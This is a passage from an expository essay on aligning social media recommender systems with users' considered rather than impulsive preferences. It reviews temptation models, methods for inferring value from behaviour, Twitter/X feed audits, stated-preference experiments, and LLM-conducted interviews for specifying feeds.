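So a feed can be worth less to a person than the best post in it. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a formula for this in 2001. They treat the options as a menu, M, from which a person will later pick one thing. Each post x has a considered value u(x), which is what it is worth to her apart from temptation, and a temptation v(x). Once she is looking at the menu, she picks the post with the highest sum of the two. Beforehand, the menu is worth

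W(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

This equals the considered value of the post she picks, minus the effort of resisting the most tempting post. That effort is the difference in temptation between the two posts, so it is zero if she picks the most tempting one.

Suppose a feed can contain an essay, a quarrel or both. Nora thinks the essay is worth much more of her time, but she finds the quarrel hard to resist. Omar coaches a debating team and has good reason to read the quarrel, but he is easily distracted by well-written essays he has no use for.

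| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered value u (essay, quarrel) | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Temptation v (essay, quarrel) | 1, 6 | 5, 2 |
| Sum u + v (essay, quarrel) | 6, 7 | 6, 7 |
| Worth of a feed with only the essay | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Worth of a feed with only the quarrel | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Worth of a feed with both | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 − 5 = 2 |

When both posts are in the feed, both people read the quarrel. Their sums are the same, so they would keep making the same choices however long the platform watched them. But Nora would prefer a feed with only the essay, and Omar would prefer one with only the quarrel. Omar does what he thinks best in either feed, but when the essay is there he has to resist it, which lowers the feed's value to him by 3.

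An engagement model would give Nora and Omar the same feed, probably one full of quarrels. A platform that distrusted engagement might hide the quarrels from both of them, which would be wrong for Omar. The platform could tell the two users apart by asking each whether they would prefer the feed with only the essay or the feed with only the quarrel.

### What comparisons of menus reveal

A chapter of Milli's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), considers people who fit Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. It proves that no algorithm can work out their preferences between menus from their choices within menus, however many choices it is given. For any person like Nora, the proof constructs one like Omar, who makes the same choices but ranks the posts in the opposite order on reflection. It replaces her considered values with any numbers that reverse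 her ranking, then sets each post's temptation so that the two still add up to the original sum.

Milli shows that a platform that treats the sums as considered values gets the right preferences between menus only if every post is equally tempting or if considered value rises exactly in step with temptation. In a simulation with ten items, this shortcut put more pairs of menus in the wrong order when a person had more to gain from restricting her own options.

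The computer can recover the preferences from comparisons between menus alone. For any two posts, it compares the menu that has both with each of the menus that have only one. If the person is indifferent between having both posts and having only the quarrel, as Nora is, then she would pick the quarrel and also finds it more tempting. If the person ranks the menu with both posts between the other two, as Omar does, then he would pick the post that makes the better menu on its own, but the other post tempts him more.

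From such answers the computer can rank all the posts by temptation and by the sum that determines choice. Twenty posts make 1,048,575 possible menus, but the worth of a menu depends only on the post the person would pick and the most tempting post, so the menus fall into at most 210 groups of equal worth. A standard method could need about 1,400 comparisons to sort 210 groups exactly, far more than anyone would answer about twenty posts. For n posts, the number of comparisons needed to sort all the menus grows at most in proportion to n² log n. If the platform can accept a small share of mistakes, it can ask the person to compare random pairs of menus and fit a linear formula to the answers, and the number grows in proportion to n log n.

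Milli's results also depend on several assumptions about the people who answer.

Users comparing feeds must foresee their own temptation. If Nora wrongly expects to read the essay whenever it is there, she will value the feed with both the essay and the quarrel at 5, the same as the feed with only the essay. The computer will then conclude that she would pick the essay. She actually reads the quarrel, so the platform could catch this mistake by checking her answers against her behaviour.

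Users must also compare feeds before temptation starts. Someone who is already looking at a quarrel is choosing within a feed rather than between feeds, so a platform that shows her two feeds and asks which she wants may get an impulsive answer.

The algorithm assumes that every answer is free of error and that no two posts tie in considered value, in temptation or in the sum of the two. In practice, errors would be a serious problem because the method relies on telling indifference from a slight preference. A platform would need several hundred answers to distinguish an even split from a split of 55 to 45.

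Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that a person who would pick the same post from two menus never prefers the longer menu. Many social media users probably do prefer it, since they like a varied feed even when they only stop to read one post.

Finally, people in the theory pick one item from a menu. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) make the same assumption in their own model in *Recommendation and Temptation*. They say it fits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where a user has consumed a post almost as soon as she sees it. So a feed of twenty posts is only roughly a menu. But the case of Nora and Omar doesn't depend on the details of the algorithm. As long as people with different considered values can behave identically inside a feed, the platform needs some evidence from outside the feed.

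### Inferring considered value from behaviour

Some researchers think that a platform can find this evidence in the records it already has, without asking anyone anything.

*MTRec* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that people's actions would maximize. In this case it infers a "mental reward", the private satisfaction a user feels after each action, by assuming that users maximize the total. For example, if someone clicks on an attractive headline, dislikes the article and then avoids the topic, the method can infer that the click was a mistake. It would not infer this about Nora's clicks, because she goes back to the quarrels every evening. Her record is the same as Omar's, so the method would assign them the same mental reward.

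*MTRec* reports that average viewing time rose by 7% in a seven-day trial on a short-video platform, but it had no user ratings to check the inferred satisfaction against. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewing time would rise if the videos had a longer span or were more moreish, so this result does not show that users were more satisfied.

Milli's proof covers only choices of posts from feeds, but platforms also record other data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people use the app as well as how long they stay. If posts become harder to stop scrolling through, people with better things to do will quit the app, while those who remain will have longer sessions. The researchers also suggest watching what happens when the app prompts users to take a break. If many leave right away, they had probably been staying on impulse. This conclusion depends on designers being right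 about how a break affects people, which Kleinberg and colleagues say designers cannot learn from the data alone.

#### Return visits

Opening the app is a choice about the whole menu, so it may be more considered than the choices people make once they are inside. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer utility from when users come back. They work at Meta, and their model is a Hawkes process, which is a formula for events that make further events more likely, as earthquakes do. Each past session raises the rate at which a user visits, and the effect fades with time:

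rate of visits = base rate + sum over past sessions of [a₁b₁ exp(−b₁s) + a₂b₂ exp(−b₂s)]

Here s is the time since the session, and a₁ is the number of extra visits the session triggers by impulse, which depends on how moreish the posts were for this user. The number triggered because the session was useful is a₂. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, respectively.

The method depends on the assumption that impulse fades faster than utility, so b₁ is larger than b₂. In most of the simulations, b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1. At those rates, 2% of the impulsive effect and 37% of the useful effect remain after one unit of time, say a day. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the standard fitting method recovers both effects if they fade at different speeds. When they set the two speeds equal, the estimates of the user's tastes had very large errors.

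Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data simulated from their own model. Ranking by the recovered utility reached the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of utility and moreishness, which stood in for engagement, lost almost half of that utility when utility and moreishness conflicted even slightly. The simulation of fading speeds used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions, although they say a platform could pool data from users who behave very similarly. The proof also requires that the posts in a session do not depend on when the user visited before, whereas real feeds respond to a user's history.

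Even with unlimited data, the fit could only separate a fast effect from a slow one, and it could not show that the slow effect is utility. Someone who has opened the same app every morning for ten years out of habit will also produce a slow effect, and the model does not cover such addictive use. A useful post can also reduce visits. If Nora finds her birdwatching group through a post and spends Sunday outdoors, she will open the app less, and the method will give that post a low score. Agarwal and colleagues concede that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They still expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, and cite earlier findings that retention rises with utility.

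#### Rare explicit signals

Twitter once put a "See less often" button on its notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used it to interpret users' other actions. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification and assumed that a user who presses the button never values the notification. They called the button an anchor because it ties the hidden fact to something the platform can observe. They then used three days of data on millions of users to estimate how likely a user was to value a notification, given each action the user might take on it.

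These numbers depend on further assumptions. The researchers set the overall chance that a user values a notification at 50%. To estimate how value affects opening and clicking, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones. They call this a heuristic that needs care.

In the final model, the probability that a user valued a notification was 65% if she clicked on it, 93% if she replied and 95% if she lingered for more than twelve seconds. An earlier version put the figure for a click at 32%, which made clicking a sign that she did not value the notification. The researchers found that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. They added a link in the model from opening and clicking to using the button that requests fewer such notifications, and the figure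 for a click roughly doubled. They judged the final model by whether its estimates matched their expectations about which actions are stronger signs of value. They did not compare the estimates with survey answers, though they list this among the checks that such a measure should pass.

The high figure for replies is odd, since Milli and colleagues point out that people reply to posts because they are angry. It may come from the assumption that a user who has opened a notification she does not value is as likely to press "See less often" after staring at it for twenty seconds as after a glance. This is false if temptation both holds her attention and keeps her from pressing the button. Nora, for example, will not press it while she is enjoying a quarrel. Long looks and replies will then seldom be followed by a press, so the model will treat them as signs that she values what she was looking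 at.

The button raises the same difficulty as menus. People press it deliberately, but they do so inside the feed, under the same temptation as everything else they do there. The researchers rejected the "favorite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations, so they knew that the method depends on how well the designer understands why people press a button.

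### Combining choices with ratings

Anwar and colleagues do not rely on behaviour alone. They combine choices with ratings that people give after they have watched or read something. They call considered value "enrichment" and assume that choices and ratings both mix it with temptation, but in different proportions:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation

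This method relies on the assumption that f is larger than c, because people think more when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, and a quarrel has a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 3. Then its enrichment must be 2 and its temptation 6. If f were equal to c, the two equations would have the same right-hand side, so the ratings would add no information. The answer also depends on the exact weights, which the platform has to estimate. For example, if ratings reflected enrichment alone, the same scores would imply an enrichment of 3.

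In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings did. Another test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The simulated users in both tests followed the model's assumptions about how people behave, so the tests cannot show whether real ratings are more considered than real choices.

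In the model, people can ignore a recommendation and do something else, which is also a reason not to rank by considered value alone. A platform has to consider what they would do instead. For example, one of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

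Suppose Nora has a 20% chance of reading an essay if the app offers it, and an 80% chance of watching a science video if the app offers that instead. The essay has an enrichment of 5 and the video has an enrichment of 3. If she would otherwise be gambling online, with an enrichment of 0, offering the essay gives her 1 on average and offering the video gives her 2.4, so the platform should offer the video. If she would otherwise be asleep, with an enrichment of 4, the averages are 4.2 and 3.2, so the platform should offer the essay, even though she will probably ignore it and go to bed. The platform can see that she left the app but not what she did next, so Anwar and colleagues suggest using a short survey to ask users what they get out of their time elsewhere.

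## How far behaviour and stated preference differ on real feeds

To see how far engagement misleads platforms in practice, Milli and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for 806 people in February 2023 with the tweets those people said they wanted.

### What Twitter picked and what users wanted

The participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They installed a browser extension that hid the page while it copied the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged the tweets from both sets in a shuffled order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author was, and said how it made them feel and whether it was political. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent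 to whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of timelines.

The chronological tweets make a useful baseline because they depend mainly on whom a person follows. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under either system, so the difference between the two timelines shows what the algorithm adds. But following an account doesn't show which of its tweets a user wants. He may follow a journalist mainly for her angriest tweets, and an algorithm that picks those out would be giving him what he wants. To rule this out, the researchers had to ask people about each tweet.

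Milli and colleagues report the effects in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much users' chronological timelines differ from one another. Tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological timelines, by 0.47 SD, or about 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They were also more partisan, meaning further to the left or right, and showed more out-group animosity, which is an author's hostility towards the other political side. Both of these differences were 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the effect on anger was 0.75 SD. Of the political tweets that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timelines. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged the tweets.

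The differences in stated preference were much smaller. Participants wanted 65% of the algorithm's tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, and said no to 13% of each. On average they valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more, by 0.06 SD. But they valued its political tweets 0.18 SD less than the chronological ones, and said no to 22% of them, compared with 16% of the chronological ones.

People wanted most of what engagement ranking showed them, and the clearest problem was with politics. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological timeline, but the extra time does not seem to come from much better tweets, at least by users' own account.

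Left-leaning participants may have disliked the political tweets more for their politics than for their angry tone. In these users' chronological timelines, 8% of political tweets leaned right, and the algorithm doubled that share to 16%.

The algorithm may also have ranked tweets by something other than predicted engagement. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, wrote about 8% of the tweets in the personalised timelines and fewer than 1% of those in the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues mention a report by the newsletter Platformer that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report is right, some of the gap between the algorithm's choices and users' answers came from that code rather than from users' clicks.

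### Ranking by users' own answers

The researchers used the answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, breaking ties at random. They also tried a variant that subtracted half a point from any tweet with out-group animosity. This penalty only breaks ties, because half a point isn't enough to put a tweet the user wanted below one she was indifferent to. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations relative to the chronological timeline.

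| | Twitter's algorithm | Users' answers | Users' answers, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

Ranking by users' answers removed most of the anger and partisanship that Twitter's algorithm had added. Some of that reduction would have happened whatever users answered, because half the tweets in the pool came from the chronological timeline. Ten random tweets from the pool would have had an anger score of about 0.24, roughly halfway between the two timelines. The users' answers account only for the further drop from 0.24 to 0.11. By the same reasoning, they account for about two-fifths of the drop in partisanship.

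The yes-or-no answers were also a coarse guide. Users said yes to nearly two-thirds of the tweets, so a typical user wanted about eleven tweets for a timeline with ten places. The new timeline was roughly the full set minus the unwanted tweets. A platform choosing from 1,700 candidates would have perhaps a thousand acceptable posts, and yes-or-no answers would not be enough to decide which to show first.

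#### A preference for one's own side

The timeline built from users' answers had the largest share of political tweets from the user's own side and the smallest share from the other side. Milli and colleagues found that it was less partisan than Twitter's timeline almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side, which users objected to less, made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% in Twitter's timeline.

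This counts against the view that bias comes from impulsive clicking and that asking people what they want will remove it. Milli and colleagues cite an earlier study of Facebook that supports that view for race and religion. In that study, ranking by engagement increased how much people saw from their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. But they suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, people asked to reflect for longer may still want a one-sided feed.

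The variant cut attacks on the other side to 17% of political tweets, and users wanted its tweets just as much, so a platform can reduce hostility without overruling users. Users had said yes to so many tweets that the variant could usually replace a hostile one with a friendlier one. But the researchers based the penalty on their own view of what is good for public discussion, and nobody asked users whether they agreed.

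Both timelines were exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered before collecting the data. Both timelines also drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Milli and colleagues point out that users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. In one respect the test was too easy, because it ranked tweets by the answers users had already given about those tweets. A live system would have to predict the answers and would get some wrong.

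### The same person's clicks and answers

The Twitter audit compared participants' answers with the choices of an algorithm trained largely on engagement, not with their clicks, which it did not record. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected both feeds and behaviour. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked them about their values, and had a language model label the values expressed in the posts those users could have seen. The labels came from a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. For each person, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if in opposite orders.

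People's values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. So people had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, and the algorithm then favoured the posts that matched less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

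Epstein and colleagues also looked at what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The posts they liked and reposted expressed values fairly close to their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. This suggests the gap depends on which behaviour a platform counts. A repost may be nearly as good a guide to someone's values as a survey answer, but people often reply to argue with posts they dislike. Yet Twitter's 2023 formula gave replies far more weight than likes.

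These results are less certain than those for the feeds because they rest on only 961 recorded actions, few of them replies, from 149 people. Values also differ from preferences about a feed. Someone who cares deeply about protecting nature may want to read about an oil spill, and may reply angrily to a politician who makes light of it, without regretting either.

#### Ten coins and one minute

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) measured clicks and answers in the same people under controlled conditions. The participants were Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and was told to react naturally. Four posts came from sources the researchers classed as low-quality: an unreliable news site, a conspiracy page and two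 highly partisan pages, one for each party. The other four came from a reliable news outlet, a fact-checker and two science publications.

Participants then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them, giving more to the kinds they wanted more of in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a person as having a gap if they had engaged with a low-quality post but gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who met the other requirements, 34 had a gap.

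That figure probably overstates how often people act against their wishes. Someone who spreads ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts will give six of the posts one coin each. If they also liked the conspiracy post in the first feed, they may count as having a gap even though they have no particular objection to conspiracy posts. The two tasks also used different posts, and a person can enjoy one partisan joke and not another. The first task had a one-minute time limit, so haste may explain some of the difference.

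Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, so they excluded the four people without this gap, leaving 20 participants. They did not try to estimate how common the gap is, which they regard as well established. The participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones but engaged with both about equally. Because the researchers selected them for having a gap, we can infer little from this result about young people in general.

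When asked to explain the gap, participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said that controversial posts attract more reactions, that companies earn money from those reactions, and that a few very active users have too much influence on what everyone sees. One remembered liking a single conspiracy post and then seeing many similar ones. These accounts plausibly explain how a real feed fills up with posts that people don't endorse, but not why participants engaged with low-quality posts in the mock feed, where everyone had the same eight posts and no algorithm was learning from their behaviour.

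In the interviews, participants arranged posts from a set of fifteen into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds had more reliable sources near the top than a feed sorted by total engagement, and they were less similar to that feed than random orderings were. Some participants thought about the list as a whole. One put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would not get too much of one kind of content.

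These feeds did not favour one political side much more than the engagement feed did, unlike the timelines that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers. Milli's Twitter result seems the better guide to what people would choose for themselves, since those users were rating tweets from their own timelines. Kim's participants were choosing for somebody else, from a set the researchers had balanced, after describing the values an ideal feed should have, and people may recommend balance to others while still preferring their own side.

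Four of the 20 produced feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose because they imagined themselves as a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

### Recommending what people ideally want

These studies show that behaviour and answers can differ, but they don't show whether people are happier when a platform follows their answers. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this experimentally in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used these ratings to train one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

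In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The models used these ratings to choose from ten further articles. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive a recommendation based on predicted actual preferences, one based on predicted ideal preferences, or a randomly chosen article. For example, the models for ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and those for actual preferences a story about a paternity scandal.

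The two kinds of model selected the same article for many participants, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they selected different ones. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
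| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less likely to choose the articles that matched their ideal preferences, and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. They were also slightly more willing to use the service again, which matters to companies worried about losing users. Both kinds of recommendation did better than random articles on every measure.

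The experiment randomly assigned which recommendation each person got, so it gives the strongest evidence here that it matters which preference a platform tries to satisfy. It is weaker evidence about clicks, because the "actual" preferences were also survey answers. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of stated preference, and a model trained on real clicks might have chosen different articles.

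Participants also had to read the recommended article whether or not they wanted to. This let the researchers compare everyone's reactions, but on a real platform a recommendation that people ignore does them little good. If an article does nothing for people who decline it, and a rating of 1 means no benefit, then recommendations based on actual preferences give an average benefit of 0.52 × 2.20, or 1.14 points, and those based on ideal preferences give 0.40 × 2.91, or 1.16. The advantage of ideal preferences almost disappears on these rough assumptions. Khambatta and colleagues found that the effect on feeling better off did not depend on people's choice to read. Ideal recommendations therefore seem to help the people who accept them, but it is unclear how many would accept them in a feed full of more tempting posts.

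The models were also fairly inaccurate. Their top-ranked article was among a person's own top three out of ten a little over half the time, compared with 30% by chance. The researchers expect that a large platform with more data would predict better and see larger effects. But their experiment covered a single article, so it can't show whether people would still feel better off after a month of personal finance tips or would have left the platform by then.

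### How considered the answers were

All of these answers are stated preferences, and they are only partly reflective. Participants in the Twitter audit had time to think, since the survey took about half an hour and Milli and colleagues suggested spending up to one or two minutes on each tweet. Before saying whether they wanted a tweet, they answered questions about its author's anger and their own, and, if it was political, about its hostility. These questions may have made them think harder, but may also have made them more likely to reject angry tweets. The word "ideally" in Khambatta and colleagues' survey calls for a more considered answer, though it may also lead people to name the article they think they ought to read. None of the participants saw how they had spent their time over the past month or had a chance to revise their answers a few days later.

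None of these studies trained a reward model on comparisons of feeds. Milli and colleagues sorted tweets by people's raw answers, and Khambatta and colleagues trained their models on ratings of single articles. Popowski and colleagues asked people to compare whole feeds, but used the answers to evaluate their system, not to train it. The evidence therefore supports asking people what they want, but does not test learning this from comparisons of feeds.

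## How to ask for a reflective comparison

Whether a comparison of two feeds captures an impulse or a considered preference depends on how the platform asks. Designers have to choose the wording and timing of the question, what information to show with it, how long people get to answer, and whether to ask for reasons.

### The wording

Suppose Nora sees two feeds, one with many political arguments and one with more local news. The platform could ask her to choose in several ways.

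| Question | What she is likely to think about |
|---|---|
| "Which would you rather scroll through now?" | Her mood, and the post that has just caught her eye |
| "Which fits your values better?" | Her principles, whether or not she wants to read about them |
| "Which would you choose as your feed for the next month?" | How she wants to spend her evenings, including the tired ones |

Small changes in wording can matter, as "actually" versus "ideally" did in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment. But if Nora is asked for her ideal feed, she might name one she doesn't intend to use. Asking which feed she wants for the next month ties her answer to a decision, especially if the platform then gives her the feed she picked. That gives her a reason to imagine using it on an ordinary day, rather than pick the local news just because it looks respectable. If she switches back after a week, the platform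 can learn from that too.

### Before, during or after use

Before people use a feed, they can only forecast how much they will like it, and psychologists have often found such forecasts to be poor. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared people's forecasts with those of recommender systems. In 2023 and 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.59 for the best recommender the researchers trained. When a member rated two films differently, the member's forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 56% for the site's predictions and 67% for the best trained recommender. The difference between 72% and 67%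 could be due to chance.

A member's earlier forecasts about other films, even similar ones, could not replace her forecast about the film itself. This suggests that a platform should ask about the particular feeds it is choosing between, not about tastes in general. But the 551 cases are only 2% of members' forecasts, and they cover only films that members went on to rate. Predicting whether you will like a film is also easier than predicting how a feed will affect your evenings over a month.

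Asking people during use lets them react to what they have just seen. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that reflective preferences emerge over time and that people can't simply state them on demand. They built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks small questions as people watch. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference for avoiding video games. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who got such prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the initiative. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use.

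Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed in the group with prompts and 20% in the group without them. However, Barua and colleagues attribute most of this difference to a part of the extension that automatically imitated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm. The trial is evidence that prompts get people to revise their preferences. It is weaker evidence that the revisions are well considered, because people answered while still scrolling.

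After use, people know how the session went. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". Their regret varied with what they had been doing, and one participant found recommended posts more regrettable than posts from subscriptions or searches. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that regret in the 2024 study was highest when people strayed from what they had picked up the phone to do, which happened in about 60% of sessions. The same paper describes research by Lukoff and colleagues on 86,402 sessions of app use. Session length did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt, but it mattered whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit.

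A platform could therefore ask users what they opened the app for and whether the feed helped. But Nora's regret about a session doesn't show which other feed she would have preferred. To judge that, she needs to see a second feed and compare the two.

### Reviewing a month's use

Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020 that users look back over a month and rate it. To turn the rating into a comparison, a platform could give Nora one ranking for two weeks and another for the next two. At the end she would see a summary of each fortnight, for example:

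- First fortnight: twenty hours in the app, five of them on quarrels
- Second fortnight: twelve hours in the app, one of them on quarrels

To jog her memory, she would also see a few randomly chosen posts from each fortnight. She would then say which ranking she wants for the next month.

A user who compares two feeds after using each for a fortnight doesn't have to predict how tempting they will be, as she would if she were shown two lists of twenty posts. She may also spend more time in the app during one fortnight than the other, so her answer can reflect a wish to spend fewer hours there. The platform has to run both rankings to measure her hours on each feed, because it does not know how long she would have used a feed she never had.

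But each user gives only one answer a month, and other things in her life may affect it. If Nora had a cold in the first fortnight, she may have spent more time on her phone whatever the ranking. Randomizing which ranking each user gets first evens this out across many people, though not for Nora herself. The summary's wording can also push her towards an answer. "Five hours on quarrels" sounds worse than "five hours on political debate", so whoever names the categories partly decides what she will disapprove of.

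Barua and colleagues' extension has a shorter version of such a review. From time to time it shows users which kinds of video they have been watching and suggests preferences based on this. It also shows how their existing preferences have affected their feed, for example that a request for science facts brought up ten matching videos in the past 48 hours. But the trial tested only the whole extension, so we can't tell how much the summaries contributed.

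### Reasons and time

Asking people for reasons makes them slow down, but their reasons may be wrong. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know which of two things they like better without knowing how they came to prefer it. A platform should therefore record the choice before asking for the reason, so that users don't pick the feed that is easier to defend. It should also give the choice more weight than the explanation.

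Users' reasons can still show designers what they have failed to measure. *Mapping the Design Space of Teachable Social Media Feed Experiences* (Feng, Koo and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 24 users of Instagram, Mastodon, TikTok and Twitter thought aloud about which posts they would want to see first. Many wanted a feed built more around individuals they cared about than around recommended content. A reward model whose features were all topics would not capture this preference, however many comparisons it learned from.

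There is less evidence about how much time people need. In the interview and dialogue experiments described next, the whole task or the conversation took 15 to 40 minutes, but the researchers did not vary the time allowed. Some people needed more than four times as long as others for the same conversation, so a fixed limit would probably rush some and bore others.

### Interviews about the feed people want

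Popowski and colleagues think people struggle to describe a good feed because they don't foresee the choices involved. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered whether that includes political satire. The researchers therefore had a language model interview people about a feed they had already described in their own words.

The interview had three main stages:

1. **Purpose.** The interviewer asked what the feed was for and how the person wanted to feel while using it. For example, it asked whether the main job of a post was to alert her to new studies or to offer critical commentary.
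2. **Relevance.** It asked which topics to include, which neighbouring topics to add, and which to leave out even though they might seem to belong.
3. **Quality.** It asked about tone, depth and other features of a post, such as whether light snark was acceptable if the information was clear.

The model asked one question at a time and usually offered examples. After each answer, the participant marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model then checked whether it had enough information to move on. Its instructions were to ask fewer than four questions per stage and to accept "no preference" as an answer.

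Participants could add or correct something one last time before they got a written specification. It stated the purpose of the feed and described which kinds of post should get each range of scores, from 0.8–1.0 for the best down to 0 for posts to avoid. One participant had asked for unbiased news from reliable sources. That participant's specification added that the news should be mainly about the United States, include a source link and a little background, and avoid an alarmist tone.

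A language model then ranked posts from Bluesky in two steps. It first filtered out posts on irrelevant topics, using a deliberately broad description of what might be relevant. It then scored each remaining post from 0 to 1 against the full specification. When the researchers combined the steps, posts on topics the person had excluded could still score well by meeting her other criteria.

#### The test with 400 people

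Half of the participants had the interview after writing their first description. The other half, the structured manual group, wrote a second description with instructions to consider what the interviewer asked about: purpose, topics, feelings, and what to prioritise or avoid. Each person then compared the feeds from their two attempts, shown side by side in random order.

| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | Neutral | Preferred the first feed |
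|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Structured manual description | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The second feed led by 19 percentage points after an interview and by 5 after written instructions. Since both groups had a second attempt, practice alone does not explain the interview's advantage. A checklist did little because many people barely changed what they had written, and some said the two feeds felt the same. Interviewed participants also reported feeling somewhat more successful and less frustrated, with about the same mental effort. However, even with random placement, they may have recognised the feed that came from the interview and favoured it because they had spent longer on it.

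The interview also led to stronger likes and dislikes. This was clearest in the earlier study of 102 people, where 22% of those interviewed had no preference between their two feeds, compared with 44% of the structured manual group. Strong preferences both for and against the interview feed were more common than after written instructions.

The interview could improve a feed a lot when it uncovered something essential. One participant asked for sports news and got a first feed that was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and the second feed was much better. But extra detail could obscure what a person cared about most. In the earlier study, another participant asked for positive posts that would help with learning and growth. The interview produced 170 words about high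 fashion, and the participant preferred the first feed because it was more positive.

Participants had approved the specifications that led to these disappointing feeds. So even after a careful interview, a person's agreement with a description doesn't prove that she wants the feed it produces. To find out, a platform has to show her the feed and let her compare it with another.

### Turning a conversation into a reward model

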